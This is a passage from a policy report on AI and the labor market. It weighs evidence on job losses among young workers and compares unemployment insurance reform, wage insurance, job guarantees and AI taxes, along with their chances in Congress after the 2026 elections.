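National surveys show a much smaller gap than the payroll records do. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew about 2 points less in the jobs most exposed to AI than in the least exposed jobs, and the true difference could be zero. The payroll records show a gap of 13 points over roughly the same period.

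The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones. Some graduates who are no longer being hired by banks and software companies may be finding office jobs in hospitals and schools. Part of the disagreement also comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey.

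The 19% gap is therefore a poor guide to the whole country. Companies in a few white-collar industries have probably cut back on hiring young people, partly because of AI. It is much less certain whether AI has reduced the number of jobs held by young people as a group.

Other research supports both halves of that conclusion:

- **Hiring.** Studies in the United States and Britain found less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs from 2022 onward, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Census Bureau research by Lee Tucker (2026), which uses government records instead of ADP's, found a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.
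- **Layoffs.** A 2026 California Policy Lab study of unemployment claims found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. That differs from the Stanford result, and it matters more for unemployment insurance.
- **The mix of occupations.** Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, measured how quickly Americans were moving between kinds of work. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the change had begun before ChatGPT.
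- **Pay and hours.** Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

The last two results are good evidence against large early job losses, but neither rules out the Stanford finding. A change among 22-year-olds in some occupations would hardly affect a measure that covers every worker, and most of the workers in the Danish survey already had jobs. The Danish data also end in 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

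### Forecasts of what comes next

Hawley's unemployment figure comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He did not give a calculation.

If unemployment reached 10%, matching the worst month after the financial crisis, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, compared with roughly 7 million now. A 20% rate would be well above the pandemic peak of 14.8%. The five years in Amodei's forecast end in May 2030, so today's 4.0% rate does not prove him wrong. He knows more than most forecasters about what unreleased models can do, but he runs a company that benefits when people believe AI is powerful.

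In August 2025, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that widespread use of AI would displace 6–7% of American workers but raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point during the transition, because most of those workers would find other jobs. If unemployment started at 4.0%, a half-point rise would set off a national trigger in the 2025 version of Wyden's bill only if it happened within about a year.

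The highest estimate came from Sanders's committee staff, who wrote in October 2025 that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They based it on ChatGPT's answers about how much of each occupation's work the technology could do. The estimate is closer to an exposure score than a forecast, since it leaves out the cost of switching to AI and any new jobs AI might create.

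At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would profitably take over only about 5% of tasks within ten years. That estimate relied on experiments with early chatbots and now looks too low.

These forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how quickly employers will change how they work and whether displaced workers will find other jobs. The employment data so far can't settle either question, but they make it hard to argue that mass unemployment has already begun.

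### Workers who are never hired

Suppose an insurer normally hires 20 graduates a year to process claims. It installs AI software, hires only eight, and lays off nobody. The 12 others it would have hired haven't lost a job, so most of them can't claim unemployment insurance.

They are also missing from most of the figures that might prompt Congress to act. The insurer files no layoff notice and adds nothing to Challenger's count. The 12 graduates aren't counted in the insured unemployment rate, and they count in the ordinary rate only while they are jobless and looking for work. A graduate who takes a few shifts at a café counts as employed, and one who goes back to school leaves the labor force.

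Of the main benefits in Wyden's bill, only the jobseeker allowance would clearly reach them. Higher regular benefits would help them only after they had found a job and lost it. If the graduate at the café earned $300 a week there and was then laid off, the 75% formula would pay $225 a week, based on the café wages.

Slow hiring also hurts laid-off workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring rates have fallen since 2022 for workers of every age, in jobs more and less exposed to AI. In such a market, a 50-year-old claims manager is less likely to be laid off, but one who is laid off will probably take longer to find another job. In Florida or Tennessee, that person's unemployment benefits would run out after 12 weeks.

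## Whether unemployment insurance suits workers displaced by AI

Unemployment insurance works best for people who will soon return to the kind of work they did before. When a factory lays off its welders in a slump, benefits pay their bills until that factory or another is hiring welders again. Equitable Growth favors longer and higher benefits, but argues that even a reformed program would fall short if AI reshaped whole occupations.

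Dana, a hypothetical 45-year-old, supervises claims processing for an insurer in Florida and earns $1,500 a week. The insurer replaces her department with AI software, and its competitors are doing the same. Like a laid-off welder, Dana needs money for the next few months, but she will probably also have to change occupations and start again at lower pay.

### What the program misses

Extended benefits depend on the unemployment rate of a whole state or the whole country, so they can fail to start when one occupation collapses. Suppose a state has 5 million people in its labor force, and 50,000 of them do work like Dana's. If half of them lost their jobs and found nothing else, the state's unemployment rate would rise by half a point, for example from 4.0% to 4.5%. That is a full point below the state trigger in Wyden's 2025 bill, and further below today's. The bill's half-point trigger uses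 the national rate, so it would switch on only if job losses on the same scale happened across the country within about a year. The extra weeks would then go to everyone who had used up regular benefits, including cooks in towns with a shortage of cooks.

Congress could tie the extra weeks to a claimant's occupation instead. States already send the Labor Department monthly figures on the broad occupations of people receiving benefits, so officials could see when unusually many office workers were claiming. Wyden's 2025 bill has no trigger of this kind. The transition wages in the new draft come closest, because the committee links them to displacement rather than the unemployment rate, but only people who retrain can get them.

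Florida would replace only 18% of Dana's pay because of its cap on benefits. Wyden's bill, with the $800 cap from the earlier example, would replace 53%.

Dana may also lose her health insurance. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) calls the loss of health insurance the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment program. People who keep their employer's plan after a layoff usually must pay the employer's share as well as their own. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF, or roughly $520 a week. That is nearly twice Florida's maximum benefit and almost two-thirds of the $800. None of the section headings in Wyden's draft mentions health coverage.

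Recent graduates are likely to be among the first people AI affects, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. Those with no work record would have only the jobseeker allowance. If set at the 2025 bill's $250 a week, the allowance would pay less than half as much as a full-time job at $15 an hour.

Wyden's bill does not address what is probably Dana's largest loss, the lower pay in her next job. Unemployment insurance ends when a person returns to full-time work, even if the new job pays far less. If Dana took a job paying 25% less, in line with the long-term losses of displaced workers in Pennsylvania, she would earn $19,500 less a year. In 13 months, that would add up to more than all the regular benefits she could draw under the bill.

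Short-time compensation, which the 2025 bill would require in every state, wouldn't help Dana either. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits Germany's version, Kurzarbeit, with helping to keep unemployment from rising during the 2008 financial crisis. But German employers cut hours because they expected orders to come back. Dana's employer has no reason to keep her on at half her hours when software does the work.

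### How benefits affect time out of work

Some conservatives think more aid would make things worse. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition*, warn that safety nets for displaced workers have failed before and could idle millions of people. (Phil Gramm is a former Republican senator from Texas.)

In *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2008), Raj Chetty gives the traditional estimates, in which each 10% increase in benefits lengthens unemployment by 4–8%. Wyden's formula would raise benefits by half for many people below the cap, from about 50% of pay to 75%. If the effect grew in proportion, the average time on benefits would rise from 16 weeks to between 19 and 22. But Chetty found that about 60% of the effect came from people who could now afford to keep looking, and the rest from a weaker incentive to work. Equitable Growth cites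 newer research, covering California from 2000 to 2020, which found that benefits did little to discourage work.

Longer benefits have a similar effect. Missouri cut the maximum by 16 weeks in 2011, and *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply* (Johnston and Mas, 2018) compared people who claimed just before and just after the change. Each week of benefits cut shortened the time without a job by about 0.3 weeks. By that estimate, raising Florida's maximum from 12 weeks to 26 would keep claimants out of work for about four weeks longer on average.

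Slower searching by some people doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs overall, because someone else may take an opening they turn down, and people on benefits keep spending money at local businesses. The main test is the benefit extensions that began in 2008, which eventually let people in some states collect for up to 99 weeks. Economists have come to very different conclusions about how those extensions affected total employment.

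Jesse Rothstein estimated in *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search in the Great Recession* (2011) that the benefit extensions raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in early 2011. At least half of that increase came from people who would otherwise have given up looking for work. The extra weeks of benefits hadn't kept them from taking a job, but they counted as unemployed because they were still looking.

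Marcus Hagedorn, Fatih Karahan, Iourii Manovskii and colleagues concluded in *Unemployment Benefits and Unemployment in the Great Recession* (2013) that benefit extensions explained most of the lasting rise in unemployment. They compared neighboring counties across state borders, which had similar economies but different maximum weeks of benefits. They argued that longer benefits lead workers to hold out for higher pay, so employers create fewer jobs.

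Christopher Boone, Arindrajit Dube, Lucas Goodman and colleagues also compared counties across state borders in *Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Aggregate Employment* (2021), but found no significant effect. Their most precise estimates ruled out a fall of more than about 0.3 percentage points in the share of people with jobs. One reason the results differ is that Hagedorn and colleagues used county unemployment figures that the government partly estimates from models, while Boone and colleagues used job counts from employers' tax records, which are more reliable for small areas.

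All these studies have to account for the fact that states got more weeks of benefits because their unemployment was high. *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis (2019), does this by looking at states that received extra weeks only because the first estimates of their unemployment were too high. Statisticians later corrected those estimates, so the study could compare these states with others whose true unemployment was the same. If longer benefits destroyed many jobs, the states with extra weeks should have done much worse, but they did only slightly worse. The study estimated that all the extensions together raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, or fewer than 500,000 people at the time.

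That is the most convincing of the four results, because mistakes in early estimates have little to do with the health of a state's economy. It doesn't support the fear that longer benefits would keep millions of people out of work, at least in a deep recession, when there are few job openings to turn down.

### The states that ended pandemic benefits early

Job openings were plentiful in the summer of 2021. About half the states ended some or all of the federal pandemic unemployment benefits in June or July, before they expired nationally in September.

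*Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube, Calvin Jahnke and colleagues, 2021) followed the bank records of nearly 19,000 people who were on benefits in late April. By early August, the early cutoffs had reduced the share on benefits by 35 percentage points and raised the share with jobs by 4.4 points, or about one more person in work for every eight who lost benefits. On average across the whole group, benefits fell by $278 a week, earnings rose by $14, and spending fell by $145.

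Harry Holzer, Glenn Hubbard and Michael Strain (2021) found a much stronger response in *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?* Using the government's monthly household survey, they estimated that unemployed people aged 25 to 54 became about two-thirds more likely to find a job after the early cutoffs. For example, if 18% normally found work each month, 30% would have found work after the cutoffs.

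The studies covered different people. The bank records come from users of a cash-advance app, who may have less money than most claimants. The survey covers all kinds of workers but reaches few unemployed people in any one state, so a few answers can swing the result. It also includes unemployed people who weren't receiving benefits and had nothing to lose from the cutoffs, so an effect of two-thirds seems too large. Both studies compare states that differed in industries, politics and how fast they had reopened.

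They agree that the cutoffs caused hardship. Holzer and colleagues found that fewer households could meet their expenses without difficulty.

Dana would face a job market somewhere between those of 2009 and 2021. There may be few openings for claims supervisors but plenty of lower-paid jobs in other fields. Higher benefits might encourage her to wait for a kind of job that no longer exists. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu argues that slower job search matters less if AI makes jobs permanently scarce throughout the economy.

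### Spending and the quality of the next job

Benefits protect spending. In *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (2019), Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank records to show that spending fell by about 6% when people lost their jobs and by about 12% when their benefits ran out. People knew when their benefits would end, but most hadn't saved enough to prepare. Wyden's bill would delay that second drop by 14 weeks in Florida.

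Supporters also hope that more time will lead to better jobs. Ryan, the finance expert, told Blake that income during retraining could keep families from taking a much lower-paying job "out of desperation." Equitable Growth cites research in which longer benefits improved the match between workers and jobs, especially for women, nonwhite workers and people with less education. It adds that wages and job matches in North Carolina got worse after the state cut benefits in 2013.

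European studies suggest that longer benefits have a small effect on pay, which can be positive or negative. *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?* (Nekoei and Weber, 2017) found that nine extra weeks of benefits in Austria raised pay in the next job by about 0.5%. *The Effect of Unemployment Benefits and Nonemployment Durations on Wages* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender, 2016) found that longer benefits in Germany slightly lowered pay, because each extra month out of work reduced it by about 0.8%. A longer search gives people more job offers, but it may also make employers warier of hiring them. Even a 1% change is small compared with the 25% that Dana stands to lose.

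### Wage insurance and Litan's plan

Wage insurance deals with that loss directly by paying displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* proposed covering half of the lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year for two years. Any permanently displaced full-time worker could qualify, whatever had eliminated the job, so nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible. States already have the wage records needed to check what a person earned before and after losing the job.

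Litan (2026), who helped write the earlier offshoring plan, presents insurance as a way to protect workers from disruption in the labor market in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. The offshoring plan would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, or roughly $6 billion at today's prices. Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016) put the yearly cost of its proposal at several billion dollars near full employment, after counting savings on unemployment benefits, and several times as much in a severe recession.

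That is well below the roughly $16 billion a year that Wyden's higher regular benefits would cost. The 2016 paper suggested paying for wage insurance with a small increase in the federal unemployment tax. But a $6 billion program would nearly double that tax, from at most $42 a worker to about $77. The cost would rise quickly if AI displaced many people in well-paid jobs. Covering half of Dana's loss would cost $9,750 a year, so covering a million people like her would cost nearly $10 billion a year.

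The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale, as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers aged 50 and over could get half of their lost earnings, up to $10,000 over two years, if their new job paid no more than $50,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. The two groups were otherwise alike, so differences in their outcomes were probably due to the insurance. It raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17%, according to AI Frontiers, and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on benefits. Workers who qualified also earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time out of work.

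*Testing a Re-employment Incentive for Displaced Workers* (Howard Bloom, Saul Schwartz, Susanna Lui-Gurr and colleagues, 1999) reports less encouraging results from a Canadian trial. Researchers picked displaced workers at random and offered to make up 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment by about four percentage points at the end of the 26 weeks but did little to reduce unemployment payments.

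The Canadian trial offered wage insurance to workers at random, so its smaller result deserves a lot of weight. The American study is useful because it covers an established program, but its result applies only to people around 50 who lost jobs to trade. Together, the studies suggest that wage insurance gets some people back to work sooner, and that Congress shouldn't count on it to pay for itself.

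Wage insurance could also draw people away from a training course that would raise their pay for longer, because it makes a worse job more acceptable. These numbers don't measure that effect. Wage insurance also pays nothing to anyone who can't find a job. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a center-left think tank, would therefore combine wage insurance for mid- and late-career workers with a national minimum for unemployment benefits.

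### A guaranteed public job

Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, has reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee that would offer people locally run jobs paying at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). A House resolution states a position, so Congress would still have to pass a law to create and fund the jobs.

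A job guarantee would avoid most of the gaps in unemployment insurance. Graduates wouldn't need a work record, no one would have to show what caused a layoff, and the jobs wouldn't depend on a state's unemployment rate. A guarantee also fits the White House's argument that being out of work does harm that money can't repair. Edwards suggests a milder version, in which workers could choose public employment instead of benefits, starting with an expansion of AmeriCorps, the national service program.

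A job guarantee at $25 an hour would be very expensive. Full-time work at that wage pays $52,000 a year, so a million participants would cost $52 billion in wages alone. Many of them might not be unemployed now. The median American worker earned $23.80 an hour in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the guarantee would offer a raise to about half of all employees. Private employers would have to match it or lose staff. Casar's publicly funded jobs would avoid that problem, because the token tax would limit how many people local agencies could hire.

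A public job guarantee appears better at providing income and purpose than at helping people return to regular careers. In *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner (2022) studied a guarantee for long-term unemployed people in an Austrian town. Participants randomly chosen to start first became better off financially and felt more secure and valued, but the study included only about 60 people. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programs in *What Works?* and found that temporary public jobs did little to help people find regular work afterward, and sometimes made it less likely.

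### Benefits run by unions

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting laid-off workers choose between their state's unemployment program and a fund run by a union or another certified worker organization. The fund would pay their benefits, help them look for work and connect them with training. Payroll contributions from employers and workers would finance it, along with federal subsidies. The state would also transfer enough money to cover the benefits of anyone who chose the fund. Unions could charge more for extra services.

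The plan also aims to rebuild organized labor. Union membership has fallen from about a third of workers in the 1950s to a tenth, and Hertel-Fernandez argues that workers now have little say over how employers introduce new technology. Sweden, Denmark and Finland have long had unemployment funds with ties to unions, and union membership there is far higher.

A union fund might have helped Dana before the layoff if it had brought in a union that could bargain over the software her office used. Its staff might also know which employers were hiring. But few office workers in insurance belong to unions, so the fund for her occupation might have to start from scratch. Letting another organization pay the benefits wouldn't make them larger or last longer, and Hertel-Fernandez says the plan should be part of a wider reform that does.

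A poll by the organization that published the proposal found that at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it. Employers, who would help finance unions, would probably fight it hard.

### Dana's income under each plan

How much each plan would help Dana depends on whether she can find another private job. This table compares her income before tax over the two years after the layoff. In one case, she finds a job after 30 weeks that pays $1,125 a week, 25% less than her old one. In the other, she finds no private job. The figures use the $800 cap for Wyden's bill and the Brookings design for wage insurance, with no age limit. The public job starts after eight weeks and pays $1,000 a week. She collects Florida's current benefits wherever Wyden's bill doesn't apply.

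| Plan | Finds a job after 30 weeks | Finds no private job |
|---|---|---|
| Current law in Florida | $86,550 | $3,300 |
| Wyden's bill, regular benefits only | $104,050 | $20,800 |
| Wage insurance | $100,425 | $3,300 |
| Wyden's bill and wage insurance | $117,925 | $20,800 |
| Job guarantee | $107,450 | $98,200 |

In her old job, Dana would have earned $156,000.

Wyden's bill adds $17,500 in both cases. If she also qualified for transition wages at the same $800, she could draw another $20,800 while she retrained. To qualify, she would have to show that AI had displaced her, which should be easier for her than for most people because the insurer closed a whole department. But if she found no job after retraining, she would have $41,600 for two years.

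The plans also change how much she gains by going back to work early. If she were offered the $1,125 job in her tenth week, under current law she would give up a $275 benefit and be $850 a week better off. Under Wyden's bill she would give up $800 and gain only $325, so she might reasonably wait for something better. Adding wage insurance would raise that gain to $512.50. Wage insurance could therefore partly offset any slowdown in job searches from higher benefits.

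The wage insurance would stop after two years, but Dana's pay could stay lower for longer. If she earned $19,500 a year less until she was 67, she would lose about $400,000 in total, and the insurance would have covered around 5% of that. A course that led to a better-paid job could be worth more to her than the insurance, since she has two decades left to work.

Of these plans, only the job guarantee would come close to supporting her if no private employer hired her. It would pay less than the $1,125 job, so she would have a reason to leave if she found a job like that, though working full-time would leave her less time to look. It is unclear whether the local agency could use someone who knows insurance claims.

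Dana can't know in her tenth week which of the two cases she is in, and Congress can't know which will be more common. Marinescu would prepare for both by giving workers displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance, and by having the government guarantee people an income if joblessness became widespread and permanent. But the help for displaced workers would again depend on proving that AI caused the job loss. The Economic Policy Institute also warns that a separate program for AI could have trouble each time it needed Congress to renew it, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did in 2022.

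## The bills' prospects in Congress

Three days after Wyden released his draft, Blake wrote that it could have little chance in the Republican-run Finance Committee. On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Wyden is now in line to chair the committee, and Schumer, who co-sponsored the draft, will be majority leader. But President Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes until he leaves office in January 2029.

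### Who controls Congress from January

Democrats gained nine Senate seats and, with the two independents who caucus with them, will hold 56 seats to the Republicans' 44. In the House, where a majority is 218 seats, they had won at least 258 by November 22, according to ABC15's *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). By December 5 the count was 260, with two Louisiana runoffs still to come.

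Wyden is poised to lead the Finance Committee, according to OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026). Richard Neal of Massachusetts is in line for a second stint as chair of the House Ways and Means Committee, where tax bills start, according to Bramwell's *House Ways and Means Chairmanship Puts Richard Neal at Center* (2026). Party leaders negotiate each party's seats on a Senate committee, usually close to its share of the chamber. On a Finance Committee of 27, that would be about 15 Democrats and 12 Republicans. The House majority normally takes more than its proportional share of seats on Ways and Means.

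The Finance Committee's Republican membership will also change, because five of its 14 Republicans (Bill Cassidy, John Cornyn, Steve Daines, Roger Marshall and Thom Tillis) retired or lost this year. Before the election, a few Republican senators were already signaling interest in joining the committee, according to National Journal's *A changing cast on Senate Finance could reshape the committee* (2026). Wyden will have to find out which of the newcomers, if any, would work with him on unemployment insurance.

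Wyden already chaired the committee during his failed attempts of 2021 and 2023. In 2021 Democrats also held the House and the White House, but with only 50 Senate seats they could not lose a single vote. They will have a larger Senate margin in 2027, but no Democratic president to sign a bill.

### What Democratic leaders plan to do first

The Democrats' initial list of priorities does not include unemployment benefits. The day after the election, Rainey (2026) reported in *Democrats Map Out Agenda Focused on Affordability* that the party would start with health insurance subsidies, Medicaid, tariffs and the war with Iran. Wyden said in a statement that day that the Finance Committee's top priorities would be "affordability for us, accountability for them."

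Schumer gave a fuller timetable on December 7, the day after he announced that he would retire in early 2029. Rainey (2026), in *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda*, describes three stages:

- In the first 100 days, Schumer would add a higher minimum wage and a ban on stock trading by lawmakers to the November list.
- Later in 2027 would come bills that need more negotiation, with AI regulation at the top.
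- An overhaul of the tax system could be among the bills that Democrats write for the next administration.

Help for displaced workers could fit into the second stage, though "AI regulation" usually means rules for the companies that build AI. A tax on those companies could easily be delayed until the third. Schumer said Trump was "unlikely to go along with these ideas" and that Democrats wanted them ready for a Democratic president in 2029. He may only be lowering expectations, but he was unusually frank in admitting that much of the agenda is preparation for 2029.

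### Where the bills stand

*Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (Casselman, May 2026) reported that Congress had not updated older retraining programs to deal with AI. Members of Congress have since proposed at least nine more bills and drafts. None of the main proposals appears to have reached a vote, even in committee.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Furthest stage |
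|---|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | 4 | 0 | Draft |
| Wyden's 2025 unemployment insurance bill | 6, plus Sanders | 0 | In Finance Committee |
| Wyden's data center taxes | 1 | 0 | Draft |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | 1 | 0 | Introduced |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | 4 | 0 | Introduced |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act (Warner) | 1 | 0 | Introduced |
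| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act (House version) | 1 | 0 | Introduced |
| Workforce of the Future Act | 3 | 0 | Introduced |
| AI Workforce Impact Study Act (Foushee) | 2 | 0 | In House committee |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, Senate | 1 | 1 | Introduced |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, House | 2 | 1 | Introduced |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | 1 | 1 | Introduced |
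| AWARE Act (Walberg) | 0 | 1 | Introduced |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (Banks) | 2 | 3 | Subcommittee hearing |

The only proposals with Republican support are ones that would collect information. Only Democrats and Sanders back the proposals that would pay workers or tax companies. These counts cover sponsors named in announcements, bill texts and press reports, so a few bills may have gained others since.

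The PREPARE Act has gone furthest. It was the focus of the July 29 hearing, held by a subcommittee that Banks chairs. Lawmakers and witnesses there broadly agreed that AI would change people's tasks before it caused widespread job losses, PYMNTS reported. That view supports passing a bill about data but gives lawmakers little reason to pass one about benefits.

All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, but none was close to passing, and their sponsors can reintroduce them within days. No sponsor seems to have publicly promised to do so yet. Wyden is the most likely to, because he has brought back some version of his overhaul in every Congress since 2021.

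The midterms hurt the PREPARE Act most. Two of its three Republican sponsors, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, lost their seats to Democrats, and Banks will lose the subcommittee chairmanship that let him give the bill a hearing. Walberg will also stop chairing the House committee that handles the AWARE Act. Hawley and Warner, the Clarity Act's lead Senate sponsors, will return, as will Rounds, Warner's partner on the commission.

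Most bills fail. Fewer than 2% of those introduced in the last Congress became law on their own, although many others passed as part of a larger bill.

### The votes each route needs

This is what Democrats would need if they all voted together and every member was present:

| Route | Senate votes | Senate Republicans needed | House votes | House Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill, president signs | 60 | 4 | 218 | None |
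| Reconciliation bill, president signs | 51 | None | 218 | None |
| Any bill, over a veto | 67 | 11 | 290 | 28 to 30 |

Democrats would need 51 votes to pass a reconciliation bill because Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, breaks ties. They could therefore pass one even if five of their own senators voted against it.

A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate without 60 votes, but the president can still veto it. In January 2016, President Obama vetoed a reconciliation bill that would have repealed much of the Affordable Care Act, and it did not become law. Trump could also veto a bill that passed because Democrats had abolished the 60-vote threshold altogether. To override him, Democrats would need the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans.

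### A reporting or data bill

Reconciliation wouldn't work for a reporting bill, because collecting information from employers barely changes federal spending or revenue. The bill therefore needs votes from four Republican senators. Hawley, Rounds and Banks have each sponsored a bill to measure or study AI's effect on jobs. If all three could agree on the same text, it would need one more Republican vote.

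That condition matters because Hawley's proposal relies on employers' reports and Banks's mainly on surveys. Four Republicans signed the March letter to the statistical agencies, exactly the number needed, but supporting a letter is a much smaller step than supporting a law that makes companies publish awkward figures. Democrats could also lose Republican support by adding fines like those in New York's bill.

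Congress could pass a data provision, such as new survey questions, as part of an annual spending or defense bill. Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block it, and he has little reason to, because his Labor Department is already building a hub for data on AI and work.

Some expansion of federal data on AI and jobs therefore looks more likely than not by the end of 2028. A requirement to report layoffs would be harder to pass, because it would reveal layoffs at federal agencies as well as companies, and nobody in the administration has asked for it.

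### A benefits bill

No Republican has sponsored either version of Wyden's overhaul, so finding four Republicans to support it as an ordinary bill would be difficult. Reconciliation is the more realistic way through the Senate. The main parts of the bill should qualify because higher and longer benefits count as federal spending. The state payroll taxes that finance them count as federal revenue, which would offset some of the cost on paper.

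Other parts are less likely to qualify for reconciliation. Requiring states to use the ABC test, or to pay benefits to people who want only part-time work, would affect spending, but opponents could argue that the effect is incidental to changing the rules. In 2021 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on such questions, found that a $15 minimum wage did not qualify, although it would have changed federal spending in several ways.

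The Senate's rule on long-term deficits would also require other provisions in the same part of the bill to cover the continuing cost of a permanent benefit. Ending bonus depreciation for data centers would not do that, because most of the revenue comes early, but Wyden's excise tax could. He therefore has a reason to combine the two drafts, which are now separate.

Democrats can spare five votes. The nine seats they gained are in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Workers in some of those states, such as Mississippi and North Carolina, have the most to gain from the bill, but employers there would also face some of the largest tax increases. A new Democratic senator from Mississippi might not want to start by voting for a tax increase. If six of the nine voted against the bill, it would fail before it reached Trump. Federal money to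 help states meet the new minimums would probably do more to keep those votes than anything else Wyden could add.

A smaller bill could draw more support. The Wyden–Crapo bill of 2024, on fraud and state administration, had sponsors from both parties. When the two senators announced the framework behind it, the National Employment Law Project welcomed new standards for online claims and for people who need to apply in person, though it objected to some other provisions (*On the Bipartisan Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity and Improved Administration Framework*). The bill would not raise anyone's weekly payment, but it would fix some of the problems that skeptics say must be fixed first, and it could pass with Republican votes.

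### When Republican presidents have accepted longer benefits

Trump looks likely to veto Wyden's permanent overhaul, given that the White House prefers training and rapid reemployment. But he signed the $600 weekly supplement in March 2020 and the $300 version that December, so he has no fixed objection to paying unemployed people more.

The closest precedent is from 1991, when Democrats had similar majorities and George H. W. Bush was president. In August, Bush signed a bill with extra weeks of benefits but declined to declare the emergency that would have released the money. In October he vetoed another. The Senate's 65 to 35 vote to override him fell two votes short. A month later, with unemployment at about 7%, he signed a compromise.

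George W. Bush's administration resisted extra weeks of unemployment benefits in early 2008. A Democratic Congress put them into a war funding bill, and Bush signed it that June.

In all three cases the economy was in or near a recession, unemployment was rising, and the extra benefits were temporary. These cases suggest that if layoffs jumped in 2027 or 2028, Congress and Trump would probably agree on an emergency program within a few months. They would be much less likely to agree on permanent minimums for every state. If AI reduced employment slowly, mostly through weaker hiring, there might never be a month bad enough to force a deal.

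The part of Wyden's overhaul most likely to pass may be its triggers for extended benefits. They would cost little until unemployment rose, and senators from both parties could see them as a cheaper alternative to another flat supplement. Republicans would still have to accept spending that starts without a new vote in Congress, which many of them dislike.

### A tax on AI or data centers

A tax clearly changes revenue, so Democrats could pass one through reconciliation without any Republican votes. It would have to start in the House, which makes Neal as important as Wyden.

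Democrats would first have to agree on what to tax. Besides the plans from Wyden, Kelly and Casar, Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use, Fortune reported. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was working on an excise tax on AI company revenues, with rates that rise with size, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). The tax would fund public jobs and retraining with a living stipend and health benefits. Reconciling this many plans usually takes a long negotiation, and Schumer has put tax reform in the stage aimed at 2029.

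The bills look very unlikely to win Republican votes. Most Republicans in Congress have signed a pledge from the group Americans for Tax Reform not to raise income tax rates or to cut deductions without lowering rates to match. Ending bonus depreciation for data centers would break that pledge, and Trump would be undoing part of his own 2025 tax law if he signed it. A new excise tax would not violate the pledge's wording, but it would probably violate its intent.

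The strongest counterargument is that data centers have become unpopular with voters in both parties. In 2026 the House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider whether data centers should cover the cost of the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Critics of data centers then found no obvious next step.

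The House vote is weak evidence of support for a tax. The bill only directs regulators to consider a rule, and its purpose is to protect households from higher electric bills. A senator could vote for it and still oppose using data centers to fund unemployment benefits. Wyden went further in November with an amendment to ban data centers on public lands, but Senate Republicans blocked a vote on it, Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026) reported. The permitting bill he sought to amend had support from both parties, so the dispute was over limiting data centers, not the bill as a whole.

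A tax on AI is therefore the least likely of the three kinds of bill to become law before 2029. It might have a better chance if the revenue went to something Republicans also want, such as lower electric bills, but then the money would not help displaced workers.

### What voters say about AI and jobs

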